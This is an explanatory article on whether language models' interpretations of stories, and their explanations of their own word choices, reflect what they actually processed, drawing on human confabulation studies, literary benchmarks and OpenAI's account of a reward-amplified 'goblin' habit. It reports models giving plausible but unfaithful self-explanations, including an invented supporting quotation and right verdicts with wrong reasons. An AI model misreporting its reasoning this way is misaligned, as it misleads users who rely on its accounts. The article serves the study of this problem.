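# What language models notice in fiction, and whether they can explain their own words

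## What a model's reading and its explanation could be evidence of

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on enormous collections of writing, including novels and literary criticism. A chat assistant that runs on one will summarise or interpret a short story when asked, and its response is the model's *reading* of the story. People often then ask why the model used a particular term, and they treat its answer, a *self-explanation*, as evidence of what the model noticed in the text.

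In an invented example, a story's narrator tells of the winter his brother drowned. In the first paragraph he says he never left the house that winter, but in the third he describes the sound of the lake ice under his boots. A user pastes the story into a chat and asks a model to interpret it, and the model calls the narrator "unreliable". When the user asks why it used that word, the model answers that the narrator contradicts himself in the third paragraph.

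A teacher would accept that answer from a student. As evidence it could bear on at least four different claims:

- The story contains the contradiction. Anyone can check this by reading the two paragraphs.
- The model registered the contradiction when it processed the story, so that something in its internal state differed from what a consistent narrator would have produced.
- The contradiction influenced the reading. Had the man stayed indoors throughout, the model would have been less likely to call him unreliable.
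- The contradiction is why the model wrote "unreliable" and not "dishonest", "confused" or "grieving".

The user can confirm the contradiction in a minute, but claims about the model need separate support. A model has *encoded* the contradiction if its internal states carry information about it, *used* it if that information affected the output, and *reported* it if the output mentions it. Any of these can occur without some of the others. A model might encode the contradiction and still write a reading that doesn't reflect it. It might also report a contradiction that played no part in the reading. "Unreliable narrator" is a stock phrase of criticism and a likely one for a first-person story about a death, so the model may have written it without using the contradiction, and picked out the lake ice only while processing the user's second question.

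### How a model produces text

Encoding and use happen inside the model, so claims about them depend on how the model processes text. A model reads text as *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, layer after layer, mixing in information from earlier tokens. When the model reaches the boots on the ice, its activations can therefore depend on the opening sentence about staying indoors. Experiments are needed to determine whether they encode anything like "this conflicts with what he said before".

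A *forward pass* is one run of the network over the text so far, and it produces a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose a model is writing its reading of a story and has reached "the narrator is", and the pass gives "unreliable" 40 percent, "haunted" 15 and "grieving" 10 (the numbers are made up, and each word is treated as one token). Then a step called *sampling* draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. Unless the operator has set the sampler to always take the most likely token, another draw could have produced "haunted", and the user would have asked about that word instead. Chance may therefore be part of the true answer to why the model wrote "unreliable".

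Many models also write out reasoning before they answer. They generate this *chain of thought* token by token, like their other text. The answer can depend on it, but how much it does is a separate question.

The model produces its explanation in the same loop, by continuing a text that now contains the story, the reading and the user's question. The explanation may draw on whatever made "unreliable" probable earlier, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that it does.

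### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, the natural language processing (NLP) researchers Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that people tend to confuse when they judge an explanation. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that it convinces a human, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects the process that led to the model's output. Their example of plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness is a system in which one component makes a decision and a second, trained on explanations supplied by people, generates text to justify it. The second component learns what a good justification sounds like, but nothing ties its text to what the first component did. In a chat model, by contrast, the same network writes both the reading and the explanation, so the two may be connected, but this isn't guaranteed.

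An unfaithful explanation can be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words supposedly behind each of its answers. It actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because highlighted punctuation would warn them that the answer is wrong, but the highlights would always misdescribe the computation. Similarly, a user may understand the story much better after the model points to the lake ice, but that doesn't show why the model wrote "unreliable".

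They argue that people cannot assess an explanation's faithfulness by judging its quality, because if they understood the model well enough to do that, they would not need the explanation. The teacher's approval therefore measures plausibility. Mistaking plausibility for faithfulness is most dangerous when someone acts on the supposed reasoning, as when a judge relies on a model's explanation of why a defendant is likely to reoffend.

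Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree. Every explanation simplifies the process it describes, so counterexamples can always be found, and it is more practical to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and kind of input. In the running example, the contradiction might have raised the probability of "unreliable" from 25 percent to 40, while the story's subject and first-person voice accounted for the rest. The model's answer would then be partly faithful, but it would mislead anyone who took the contradiction as the whole cause.

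### People explaining their own choices

Psychologists documented the same gap in people decades earlier. They call it *confabulation* when someone makes up a sincere-sounding explanation without access to the real cause.

The best-known statement of the case is *Telling More Than We Can Know*, by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977). In one of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs, some of which the researchers had chosen to influence answers in a later task. For instance, they expected students who had learned "ocean-moon" to be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the target words, from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but almost none cited them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used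 it. In the terms used above, the students had encoded the cue and some of them had used it, but they reported something else.

In another study, passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. "It was on the right" was a more faithful explanation than "the weave is better", but it sounded less plausible.

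In the experiment closest to the running example, Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown while washing her. Some copies lacked a passage about the baby's messy crib, some lacked a physical description of the baby, and some lacked both. The cuts made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported, with averages differing by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Yet 86 percent of those who had read the crib passage said that it had increased the impact. They credited a real and obviously relevant passage with an effect that the comparison did not detect, and a model that cites the third paragraph could be doing the same. However, the researchers concede that participants may have sensed which answer the experimenter wanted, and an unchanged average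 does not prove that the passage affected no individual reader.

Students whose copies lacked the passages predicted almost exactly the effects that students who had read them claimed to have felt. This fits the core of Nisbett and Wilson's theory, which is that people asked to explain a response judge which causes would be plausible, much as an outsider would, and that this judgement feels like introspection.

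Nisbett and Bellows tested the theory more precisely. Women read a job applicant's file in which the researchers varied five details, such as her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated the applicant and then said how each detail had influenced them. Other women, the observers, saw only a one-line description of each detail and guessed its influence.

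| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports against true effects (correlation) | Readers' reports against observers' guesses (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

Readers were right about what influenced their judgments of intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count, but observers were just as accurate (.98). So a correct explanation does not show that people have access to the cause, because a good theory of what usually matters would also produce one. Critics replied that some of the statistical tests were inappropriate and that a reanalysis of the same data shows that people did have access to their own processes. Nisbett and Wilson's claim was also narrower than its reputation suggests. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they allowed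 that people might do better if they were interrupted during the process and told to attend to it.

In experiments on split-brain patients, the experimenter can know what caused a particular choice. Surgeons had cut these patients' corpus callosum, the main connection between the two hemispheres, to relieve epilepsy. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes one test in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998). The left hemisphere, which controls speech, saw a bird's foot, and the right hemisphere saw a snow scene. The patient then chose matching cards, pointing to a chicken with the right hand and a shovel with the left. When the experimenters asked about the shovel, the patient said it was for cleaning out the chicken shed. The snow scene had caused the choice of the shovel, but the patient didn't mention it. Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux named the capacity that produces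 such answers the "interpreter".

De Haan, Corballis and colleagues later pointed out in *Split-Brain* (2020) that split-brain patients can say whether and where a stimulus appeared anywhere in the visual field, so a patient who said he saw "nothing" may have meant that he could not identify it. Experiments with one patient, DDC, in *Visual integration across fixation* suggest that his automatic visual processing was split but his deliberate processing was unified. The shed is still the wrong explanation for the shovel, but it is too simple to say that the patient gave it because his speaking half had no information at all.

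Healthy people do something similar. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked participants why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13 percent) immediately, or 26 percent by the most generous count, which included suspicions they voiced afterwards. Raters who did not know which faces had been swapped found the explanations of swapped faces as detailed, emotional and certain as the explanations of real choices. Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair after they had chosen a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when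 the face in their hand was solemn, so the real decision sometimes still influenced the explanation. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches.

### From people to models

In these experiments, people give fluent, specific and confident explanations for choices they never made, so an explanation with those qualities doesn't prove that the explainer had access to the cause. Anyone who wants to rely on the same qualities in a model's explanation would have to show separately that they accompany access in models.

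A researcher can also borrow a control from the experiments by giving the story and the word "unreliable" to a person or another model that had no part in the reading, and asking why a critic might use the word. If this outsider also points to the lake ice, the first model didn't need access to its own workings to give its answer. The answer may still be correct, as the reports about intelligence were.

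The studies of shoppers and patients do not establish that models confabulate, or how often. Embarrassment can affect shoppers' explanations and severed hemispheres can affect patients', but a model has neither problem. The exact text of the story and of the model's own reading is also normally still in its context when the user asks for an explanation. However, models learned to explain from human writing and have presumably absorbed human theories about what makes a reader distrust a narrator, so they could give very human explanations for behaviour whose causes are quite unlike those in people. Models are also easier to test than people. A researcher can run the same model on the *Rabbit, Run* extract with and without the crib as often as needed, whereas a student can read it for the first time only once.

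Some direct evidence from models resembles the human pattern. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four models from 2025 (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) a data-submission task that rejected every attempt, and had them rate their own "aversiveness" from 1 to 7 at each step. One tool did nothing but was described as returning the model's processing to a neutral baseline. After the models used it, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, although the task was still impossible. A tool with a neutral description produced smaller drops. The ratings changed the way a reader of the description would expect, as the students' reports about the crib did. However, the models were rating a current state, not explaining why they chose a word. Szeider also leaves open the possibility that the description changed something inside the models and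 that the ratings tracked this change correctly. We can't tell from the ratings alone, because an unfaithful report would produce the same drop.

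## What a model's account of a story shows that it noticed

A model's reading of a story can be evidence of what it noticed, even if nobody asks the model to explain itself. If the reading mentions the boots on the lake ice, and that detail could only have come from the story, then information about the boots reached the output. A model that doesn't mention the boots may have missed them or left them out. A small case from 2026 includes both mentions and omissions. It concerns a story that conveys nearly all of its plot through *subtext*, meaning the reader has to infer what the text never states.

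### Three readings of "The Distaff Texts"

"The Distaff Texts" is a short story told in letters from an enslaved scholar to a free man. The scholar discusses which old books are forgeries and passes on gossip from his master's estate. He constantly praises his master and mocks the idea of educating women. The gossip is about his lover, Phoebe; Jessica, a girl his master recently bought; and Julian, a rich recluse. Julian studies books with an ancient computer, and his sister Elizabeth meets visitors in his place. The scholars blame a demon, Belial, for the forgeries.

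One reader wanted to see how models handle fiction outside their training data. The reader pasted the story into ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with a one-line prompt asking for an in-depth analysis or summary, then compared the responses with the reader's own interpretation.

| Hidden element | ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
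| The narrator, Phoebe and Jessica are poisoning the master | Found | Found | Found, with the poison named |
| The narrator's servility is a deliberate cover | Largely missed | Largely missed | Found |
| Jessica is a child, and the master is abusing her | Found, with little evidence | Found, with evidence | Missed |
| Julian is really Elizabeth | Hinted at | Elizabeth not mentioned | Found |
| Belial stands for machine-written text | Missed | Missed | Missed |

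The clues to the poisoning are scattered over several letters. The narrator mentions a purification method that leaves a sweet-tasting residue that is unsafe around children. Later the master develops gout and keeps asking for wine, which Jessica serves. All three models inferred the plot, but only Gemini identified the poison as lead acetate, once known as "sugar of lead". It also noticed that the narrator calls his master's mood "saturnine", a word that means gloomy and has an old association with lead.

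A critic could call the narrator "unreliable" under any of three interpretations, so the label alone would not show which one a model had reached. Claude described a man who could not or would not see the abuse clearly, and who revealed more than he realised. ChatGPT described a man still compromised by his master's way of thinking. In the reader's interpretation, the narrator sees everything and writes like a loyal slave in case somebody intercepts the letters.

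None of the models connected Belial with AI. Julian's computer turns words into numbers and finds a statistical signature in nine of every ten books. The reader took this to be a version of Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. The reader found the connection with AI more obvious than the poisoning, and doubted that this was only because the story appeared on a forum where people often discuss AI. The models may have missed it because their training data contain many indirectly described crimes but few stories about the future of machine writing. The reader also wondered whether safety training makes models slower to recognise harm that AI might do. The three responses don't show which explanation is right.

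These results can't support a ranking of the models either. The reader ran each model once, and sampling could have produced a different reading on another run. The table also scores the models against one person's interpretation, which the reader acknowledged might be wrong. Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026) point out in *From annotation to reasoning* that literary scholars can disagree with an interpretation and still recognise that it is well supported. They propose that experts separately judge whether a response contains errors such as invented evidence, how well it connects the evidence to its reading, and how plausible the reading is. By that standard, Claude's account of Jessica earns credit for the phrases it cited from the letters, and its reading of the narrator as self-deceiving might be defensible even though this reader rejected it.

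### Why an omission is weak evidence

Another commenter agreed that the models had probably failed to notice what they left out, but hesitated to bet on it because models can be cautious about taboo subjects, especially in the first response of a conversation, and may have noticed things they didn't spell out. The commenter was willing to bet, at favourable odds, that in a longer conversation Gemini would mention the abuse and Claude would say who Julian is.

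Caution about taboos does not explain the table very well. Claude stated the abuse, the most sensitive element, and left out Elizabeth, who is not sensitive at all. Gemini claimed that Jessica was biologically male rather than saying nothing about her. A more ordinary explanation for some of the gaps is that every summary is selective. A critic writing a single page would also leave out most of what they had noticed.

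A mention is much more informative, and the reason is a matter of probability:

*odds that the model registered the element, after a mention = odds before × (how often a model that registered it would mention it ÷ how often a model that didn't would mention it anyway)*

Suppose a model that has registered Julian's identity mentions it in 60 percent of its readings, and a model that hasn't guesses it in 2 percent. One mention then multiplies the odds that the model registered the identity by 30. One omission divides those odds by only about 2.5, because a model that registered the identity would still leave it out 40 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for a model that hadn't. These numbers are invented, but the asymmetry doesn't depend on their exact values. The word "unreliable" is even weaker evidence that a model registered the lake ice. If the contradiction raises the probability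 of the word from 25 percent to 40, as in the earlier example, seeing it multiplies the odds by just 1.6.

A remark is therefore strong evidence when it would be hard to make without the relevant part of the story. It has to be specific, because a vague remark fits many stories. It also has to be correct, because models can invent details, and based on the text, because the model may otherwise have got it from somewhere else. "The narrator is hiding something" is too vague, but Gemini's connection between the sweet residue, the gout and "saturnine" meets all three conditions.

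Even a remark like that doesn't show when Gemini made the connection with lead, because the story was still in its context as it wrote. The remark also doesn't show that the poison influenced anything else in Gemini's reading.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Asking every model about the same details can make omissions less ambiguous. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) does this with a benchmark called NoCha. People who had recently read new novels wrote pairs of claims, one true and one false, about the same event or character. NoCha has 1,001 pairs about 67 books, 63 of which came out in 2023 or 2024.

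An example pair of claims on NoCha's website is about the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that a character cannot work out what kind of portal a certain key opens, and the false one is that she can. She fails because the key is actually the cure for a poison. The model received the entire book and one claim at a time, and had to write a short explanation before answering true or false. It earned credit only if it judged both claims in a pair correctly, so random guessing would score 25 percent.

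The best model, GPT-4o, scored 55.8 percent, and none of the open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) did better than guessing. When new readers of the same books checked 152 of the claims, they agreed with 97.4 percent of the labels. That figure is for single claims, so a human score for pairs would be slightly lower, but still far above GPT-4o's. The leading models did best when one or two sentences were enough to judge a pair (59.8 percent) and worst when the evidence was spread over the whole book (41.6 percent), like the clues to the poisoning in "The Distaff Texts".

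Three of the researchers then checked the explanations for seven books that they had read themselves. Even when the verdict was right, the explanation was often wrong:

| Model | Correct verdicts with an incorrect explanation |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 21.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 45.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.9% |

GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim about who helped dispose of a body in one thriller, but part of the quotation it gave as evidence wasn't in the book. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected a false claim about Nora Roberts's *Inheritance* for the wrong reason. The claim was false because it made a man the cousin of the wrong character. Claude accepted that part and said instead that the man wasn't really trying to solve the mystery, although he was.

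A grader who looked only at the verdict would have concluded that Claude knew the family tree. However, a wrong explanation can still be faithful. Claude may really have rejected the claim because it misunderstood the man's role. If so, it described its reasoning accurately but got the novel wrong, and its verdict was right by luck, which is common when there are only two possible answers.

A model can report the clues in a story but not what they imply. Another claim about *Inheritance* was that its ghost is benevolent. She plays music to cheer up the heroine and protects her from an evil spirit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned the music and wrote that the ghost seemed helpful at times, but it judged the claim false because the text never explicitly states that she is benevolent. The prompt may have encouraged this literalism, since it told the model to answer "false" if any part of the statement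 was false based on the text.

The paired design also produced direct evidence that a model's denial can mislead. In a detective novel by Benjamin Stevenson, the narrator hints early on at how the first victim will die. One model correctly identified these hints when it judged the true claim about them, but said that no such hints existed when it judged the false claim. Anyone who had tested only the false claim would have concluded that the model could not find the hints.

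These results are out of date, because all of the models have since had successors. *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) already reported a leading NoCha score of 67.4 percent for OpenAI's o1-preview. Pham and colleagues also trained small models on claims that other models had generated from chapter outlines and summaries. One of these small models improved from 27.9 to 76.0 percent on new claims of that kind, but only from 16.5 to 32.2 percent on NoCha. They suggest that NoCha's human-written claims often depend on details that the outlines leave out. If so, a model's summary misses many of the details that people notice in a novel.

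### Finding the passage that a critic quoted

A true-or-false question identifies the detail that matters. *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (Thai and Iyyer, 2025) tested something closer to what critics do. Models were given the full text of a classic novel and an excerpt of published criticism with a quotation from the novel removed, and were asked for the missing passage. They had to work out which of the novel's thousands of sentences would support the critic's point.

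Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right passage in 64.7 percent of the 292 examples, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1, in only 29.1 percent. On a subset of 40, Gemini scored 62.5 percent and a human expert 55 percent, a difference of three passages. The only expert tested was one of the researchers, and she had vetted the examples beforehand, which could have given her an advantage. The result supports the claim that Gemini was competitive with a trained reader at this task, but not that it was better.

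One critic calls Chillingworth, the wronged husband in *The Scarlet Letter*, a figure out of melodrama. The three best models all supplied a description of his uneven shoulders. The expert considered the same passage but rightly chose another, in which a "writhing horror" twists across his face, because its exaggeration and violent movement fitted "melodrama" better. The models had found the correct character in roughly the correct scene, but they had not matched the style of the passage to the critic's word.

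In an example from *Frankenstein*, Gemini and the expert chose the same wrong passage, about the public's reaction to a speech in court. Their choice fitted the critic's argument well enough that a teacher might have accepted it. A wrong answer here therefore shows that the model disagreed with a particular critic, but it may not have misread the novel.

Gemini's score rose to about 80 percent on 39 examples in which the excerpt of criticism repeated words from the missing quotation. The repeated words gave the model something to search for, much as a user does by asking whether the third paragraph contradicts the first.

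### Tests of close reading

*Close reading* is the practice of building an interpretation from small details of wording and form. In *KRISTEVA*, Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) turned student essays from a university literature course into 1,331 multiple-choice questions. Some ask which stylistic features a passage has, and others ask what purpose a feature serves or how it relates to the work's historical context. The models scored between 49.7 and 69.7 percent, compared with about 25 percent for guessing.

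Sui and colleagues report that models trailed experienced readers on ten of eleven tasks, but that comparison uses the best of three human scores on each task. Overall, the three readers averaged 65.6 percent, lower than the best model. On one task they scored 75, 0 and 0 percent, so the human baseline is too unstable to show who reads better. The multiple-choice format matters more here because it puts the correct interpretation in front of the model. A right answer shows that the model could recognise a good reading, but not that it would have produced one.

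Open-ended questions avoid this problem. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 236 questions that linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote along with ideal answers. Human experts gave the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 72.3 percent of the available marks. The models averaged 35.1 percent on the 40 literary analysis questions, but that average includes small models and two that were not trained to follow instructions and scored close to zero.

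Foster and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol grade answers to reworded versions of the questions on three criteria. For literary analysis, the answers averaged 83.7 percent for relevance, 36.9 percent for accuracy and 27.6 percent for coverage of the ideal answer. A typical answer therefore stayed on the subject but left out most of what the expert thought essential. As with "The Distaff Texts", a low coverage score doesn't show whether the model noticed the points it left out. Low accuracy is a clearer sign of trouble, because it means the answer contains false claims about the passage.

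Researchers have also tested whether models can identify unreliable narrators, the judgement in the running example. *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three forms of unreliability. The least abstract is "intra-narrational" unreliability, which shows within the narrator's own account, as when the man who never left the house describes the ice under his boots. The researchers had experts label first-person texts and tested six models on them, with and without extra training. They concluded that the task was very difficult. So a model that readily writes "unreliable narrator", perhaps partly out of habits acquired in training, may still be poor at telling which narrators are unreliable.

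### Memorised criticism

A model can make a specific, correct and well-supported remark about a famous work without having worked anything out from the text. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) explains subtext using George Orwell's *Animal Farm*, which criticises Stalin's Soviet Union without mentioning either. A model that identifies the target may be drawing on the story, or on decades of essays and study guides that give the same reading. The allegory of Belial works in a similar way, but nobody had published a study guide to it, and all three models missed it.

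In the calculation above, memorised criticism raises the probability that a model would make the remark even if it hadn't noticed the relevant details. If 95 percent of a model's readings would mention Stalin without using the details of the book, then a mention of Stalin is almost no evidence that the model noticed them.

Changing the names does not reliably solve this. Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from novels in which the makers of another benchmark had renamed the main characters and places. The model recognised the original novels and identified the changes. This is partly why they used recent books and did not release most of their claims, which companies might otherwise use to train models.

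How much memorisation helps depends on the question. Using 479 public-domain novels, Pham and colleagues found that possible exposure to the books in training made no difference to how well baseline models, which had not been trained for the task, judged claims about the novels. Those claims combine small plot events, which critics seldom discuss in that form. Memorisation is more likely to help a model interpret a famous passage, because critics have already published interpretations of it.

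A model's familiarity with a text can also mislead it. One of Foster and colleagues' questions quotes Othello's declaration that he loves Desdemona, which begins "Excellent wretch!", and asks how it demonstrates his jealous suspicions. He has no such suspicions at that point in the play, so a good answer has to reject the premise, even though jealousy is the best-known fact about Othello. Models averaged 25.4 percent on the category of questions with misleading premises or deliberately altered wording. Another question presents Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style of a chatbot and asks what effect the change has. Human graders gave all 17 models zero. The speech is among the most discussed in English, but the existing criticism concerns Shakespeare's version rather than the parody.

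### Getting better evidence from a reading

An unpublished story gives the best protection against memorised criticism. A newly published one is almost as good if the assistant can't search the web for other readers' comments, but it soon loses this advantage as readers discuss it. A model trained on the discussion of "The Distaff Texts", for example, could repeat that page's list of the story's hidden elements. Obscure fiction is a compromise, since it may be in the training data but has attracted little criticism. Fiction.liveBench, for instance, has 36 questions about 30 stories from a site for amateur writers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes the questions as requiring inferences from implicit information.

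A user who needs to use a well-known work can first ask the model about it without supplying the text. If the model makes the same remark again after reading the text, that is little evidence that it noticed something there. Hershcovich and colleagues recommend a related comparison between readings based on a single passage and on the full text, which can show what the additional context contributes.

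The wording of a prompt can also give away part of the answer. "What is the narrator hiding?" reveals that he is hiding something, so a model could respond with a standard list of things that narrators hide. "Analyse this story" gives no such hint. With yes-or-no questions, models may also favour one answer. In the NoCha tests, GPT-4 Turbo judged 78.8 percent of the false claims correctly but only 57.2 percent of the true ones, while Claude 3 Opus was better with the true claims. A user who asks "Is Julian really Elizabeth?" can check for this bias by also asking, in a fresh conversation, about an identity that the story rules out. If the model says yes to both, its first answer is not evidence that it noticed anything about Julian's identity.

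Repeated runs help distinguish a remark that a model rarely makes from one it never makes. If a model mentions Elizabeth's secret in 30 percent of its readings, a single run will miss it 70 percent of the time, but ten runs will all miss it less than 3 percent of the time (0.7^10). If 30 runs produce no mention, the true rate is probably below 10 percent. The runs should be separate conversations, because a second answer in the same conversation can copy the first.

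Varying the prompt's wording is also worthwhile. Foster and colleagues prepared up to ten versions of each question, or 2,131 prompts per model. The ranking of the models hardly changed between the original questions, which people graded, and the reworded ones, which Sol graded. A model's score on an individual question was less stable, differing by at least one point on a two-point scale in about a fifth of cases. The change of grader may explain some of these differences, but they are a good reason not to judge a model by one answer.

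Someone then has to check the remarks against the story, and giving that job to another model is risky. In one of Foster and colleagues' questions, a man in a bright shirt gives a woman a gardener's phone number. She asks where he got the number, and he says he picked it up in a vintage shop. The joke is that a "number" can also be a piece of clothing. One model explained that he had bought a vinyl record with a song about a gardener. No vinyl record appears in the text, but Qwen3 14B, a small model acting as grader, gave this explanation full marks. Sol gave it zero. The invented explanation offered two meanings of one word, as a correct answer would, and a grader that doesn't return to the text may accept it for that reason alone.

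Follow-up questions can recover things that the first response left out, as long as the questions don't contain the answer. "Who is Julian?" is better than "Why does Julian never appear in person?", which already points to the secret. The user can ask the same open question about characters who have no secret, to see whether the model invents one. Challenging the model's reading is less useful, because the model may change its answer only because the user seemed to want a different one. Hershcovich and colleagues warn that a model can become so compliant that it gives up a well-supported reading whenever someone challenges it.

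A good follow-up question could settle the commenter's bet about Claude and Elizabeth, but not the disagreement behind it. If Claude answered "Who is Julian?" by saying that he is Elizabeth, that would show it could find the secret when asked about Julian. But it might have noticed the secret during the first reading and left it out, or found it only when asked. Telling which happened would require evidence from inside the model, recorded while it was producing the first response.

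## Where the words in a model's account come from

A model can take an observation from a story and the word for it from somewhere else. The story about the drowned brother includes the boots on the lake ice, but its narrator never calls himself "unreliable". That word may still have come from the story, from the prompt and earlier conversation, or from habits the model acquired in training.

Sometimes a model takes a word almost directly from the story. If a neighbour had said that nobody could rely on the man's memory, "unreliable" would be close to a repetition. Such borrowing can look like a habit. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), two versions of Meta's Llama model continued medical abstracts, and one used the noun "radar" about 27 times as often as the other. Several of the abstracts discussed radar, and only that version wrote about the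 subject in its continuations.

The conversation also affects which words a model uses. A user who asks "Can we trust this man?" before the model gives its reading probably makes the word "unreliable" more likely to appear in it. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compared the grammar of models' replies with the turn just before them and with an unrelated turn. Across sixteen models, the extra reuse attributable to the real preceding turn was greatest for rare constructions. The study covered grammar, so the effect on vocabulary may differ. Companies also often put a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that users can't see, before the user's first message.

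Habits from training are the hardest to spot, because no text in the conversation reveals them. OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of one such habit.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) includes "because ovens are filthy little goblins" among the phrases that users reported. If a user had asked about that phrase, the model might have answered that ovens are dirty and temperamental, a plausible reason to compare them to goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a very different account of how the creature metaphors arose.

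After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 percent, but OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

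The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT offered. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The system prompt for this personality was part of the explanation. In it, OpenAI told the model to be playful and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world, though the passages it published don't mention any creatures. Mentions of goblins also seemed to become more common with each release, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them.

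In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces many outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes the kinds of output that score well more likely. OpenAI compared outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited. Because OpenAI compared outputs within each task, the result can't be explained by the words appearing in tasks where every output scored well.

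The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, so it did not explain the goblins that appeared elsewhere. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. It concluded that the habit had transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it.

The habit could also reinforce itself. Companies reuse some of a model's outputs as examples in *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate sample responses. If those examples contain goblins, the next model learns to write about goblins without being rewarded for it. OpenAI found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking after OpenAI retired the Nerdy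 personality in mid-March 2026. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. It also added an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. So a prompt the user never sees can explain why a word is missing as well as why it appears.

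OpenAI found the cause by comparing outputs, rewards and training data. The post reports no test of the model's own explanation. A conversation about ovens would not have contained any information about the reward. Models can sometimes describe tendencies they acquired in training, so the model might still have answered correctly. But even a correct description, such as "I tend to use creature metaphors", would have left out the reward that produced the tendency.

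The evidence that the reward was responsible is strong but incomplete, since OpenAI does not report training a model with only the reward removed. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the spread under more controlled conditions in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned small models on responses that always contained "goblin", each under one fixed system prompt, and then tested them under other prompts. A version of Qwen3-4B trained under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" used "goblin" in 56.0 percent of responses under that prompt and 39.4 percent under the others. But after training under a "Playful Mentor" prompt, the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than the average under the others.

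This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's account, in which the habit spread beyond a playful persona, because the two used different measures. If mentions rose from 1 percent to 3 percent under the Nerdy prompt and from 0.01 percent to 0.03 percent without it, they would have tripled in both cases but still be rare outside the persona. Zhao and colleagues also found that earlier training can remove the barrier. When they first taught models to say "goblin" with no system prompt and then continued the training under persona prompts, the average gap between the training prompt and the others fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. This resembles the fine-tuning loop only if the goblins in OpenAI's data appeared in ordinary responses as well as Nerdy ones.

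### Words that raters like

A single badly designed reward produced the goblins. Other overused words may come from a more ordinary part of training called learning from human feedback, in which people compare two responses and the company trains the model towards the kind they prefer. Many researchers suspect that this made early chatbots overuse the word "delve", the best-known example.

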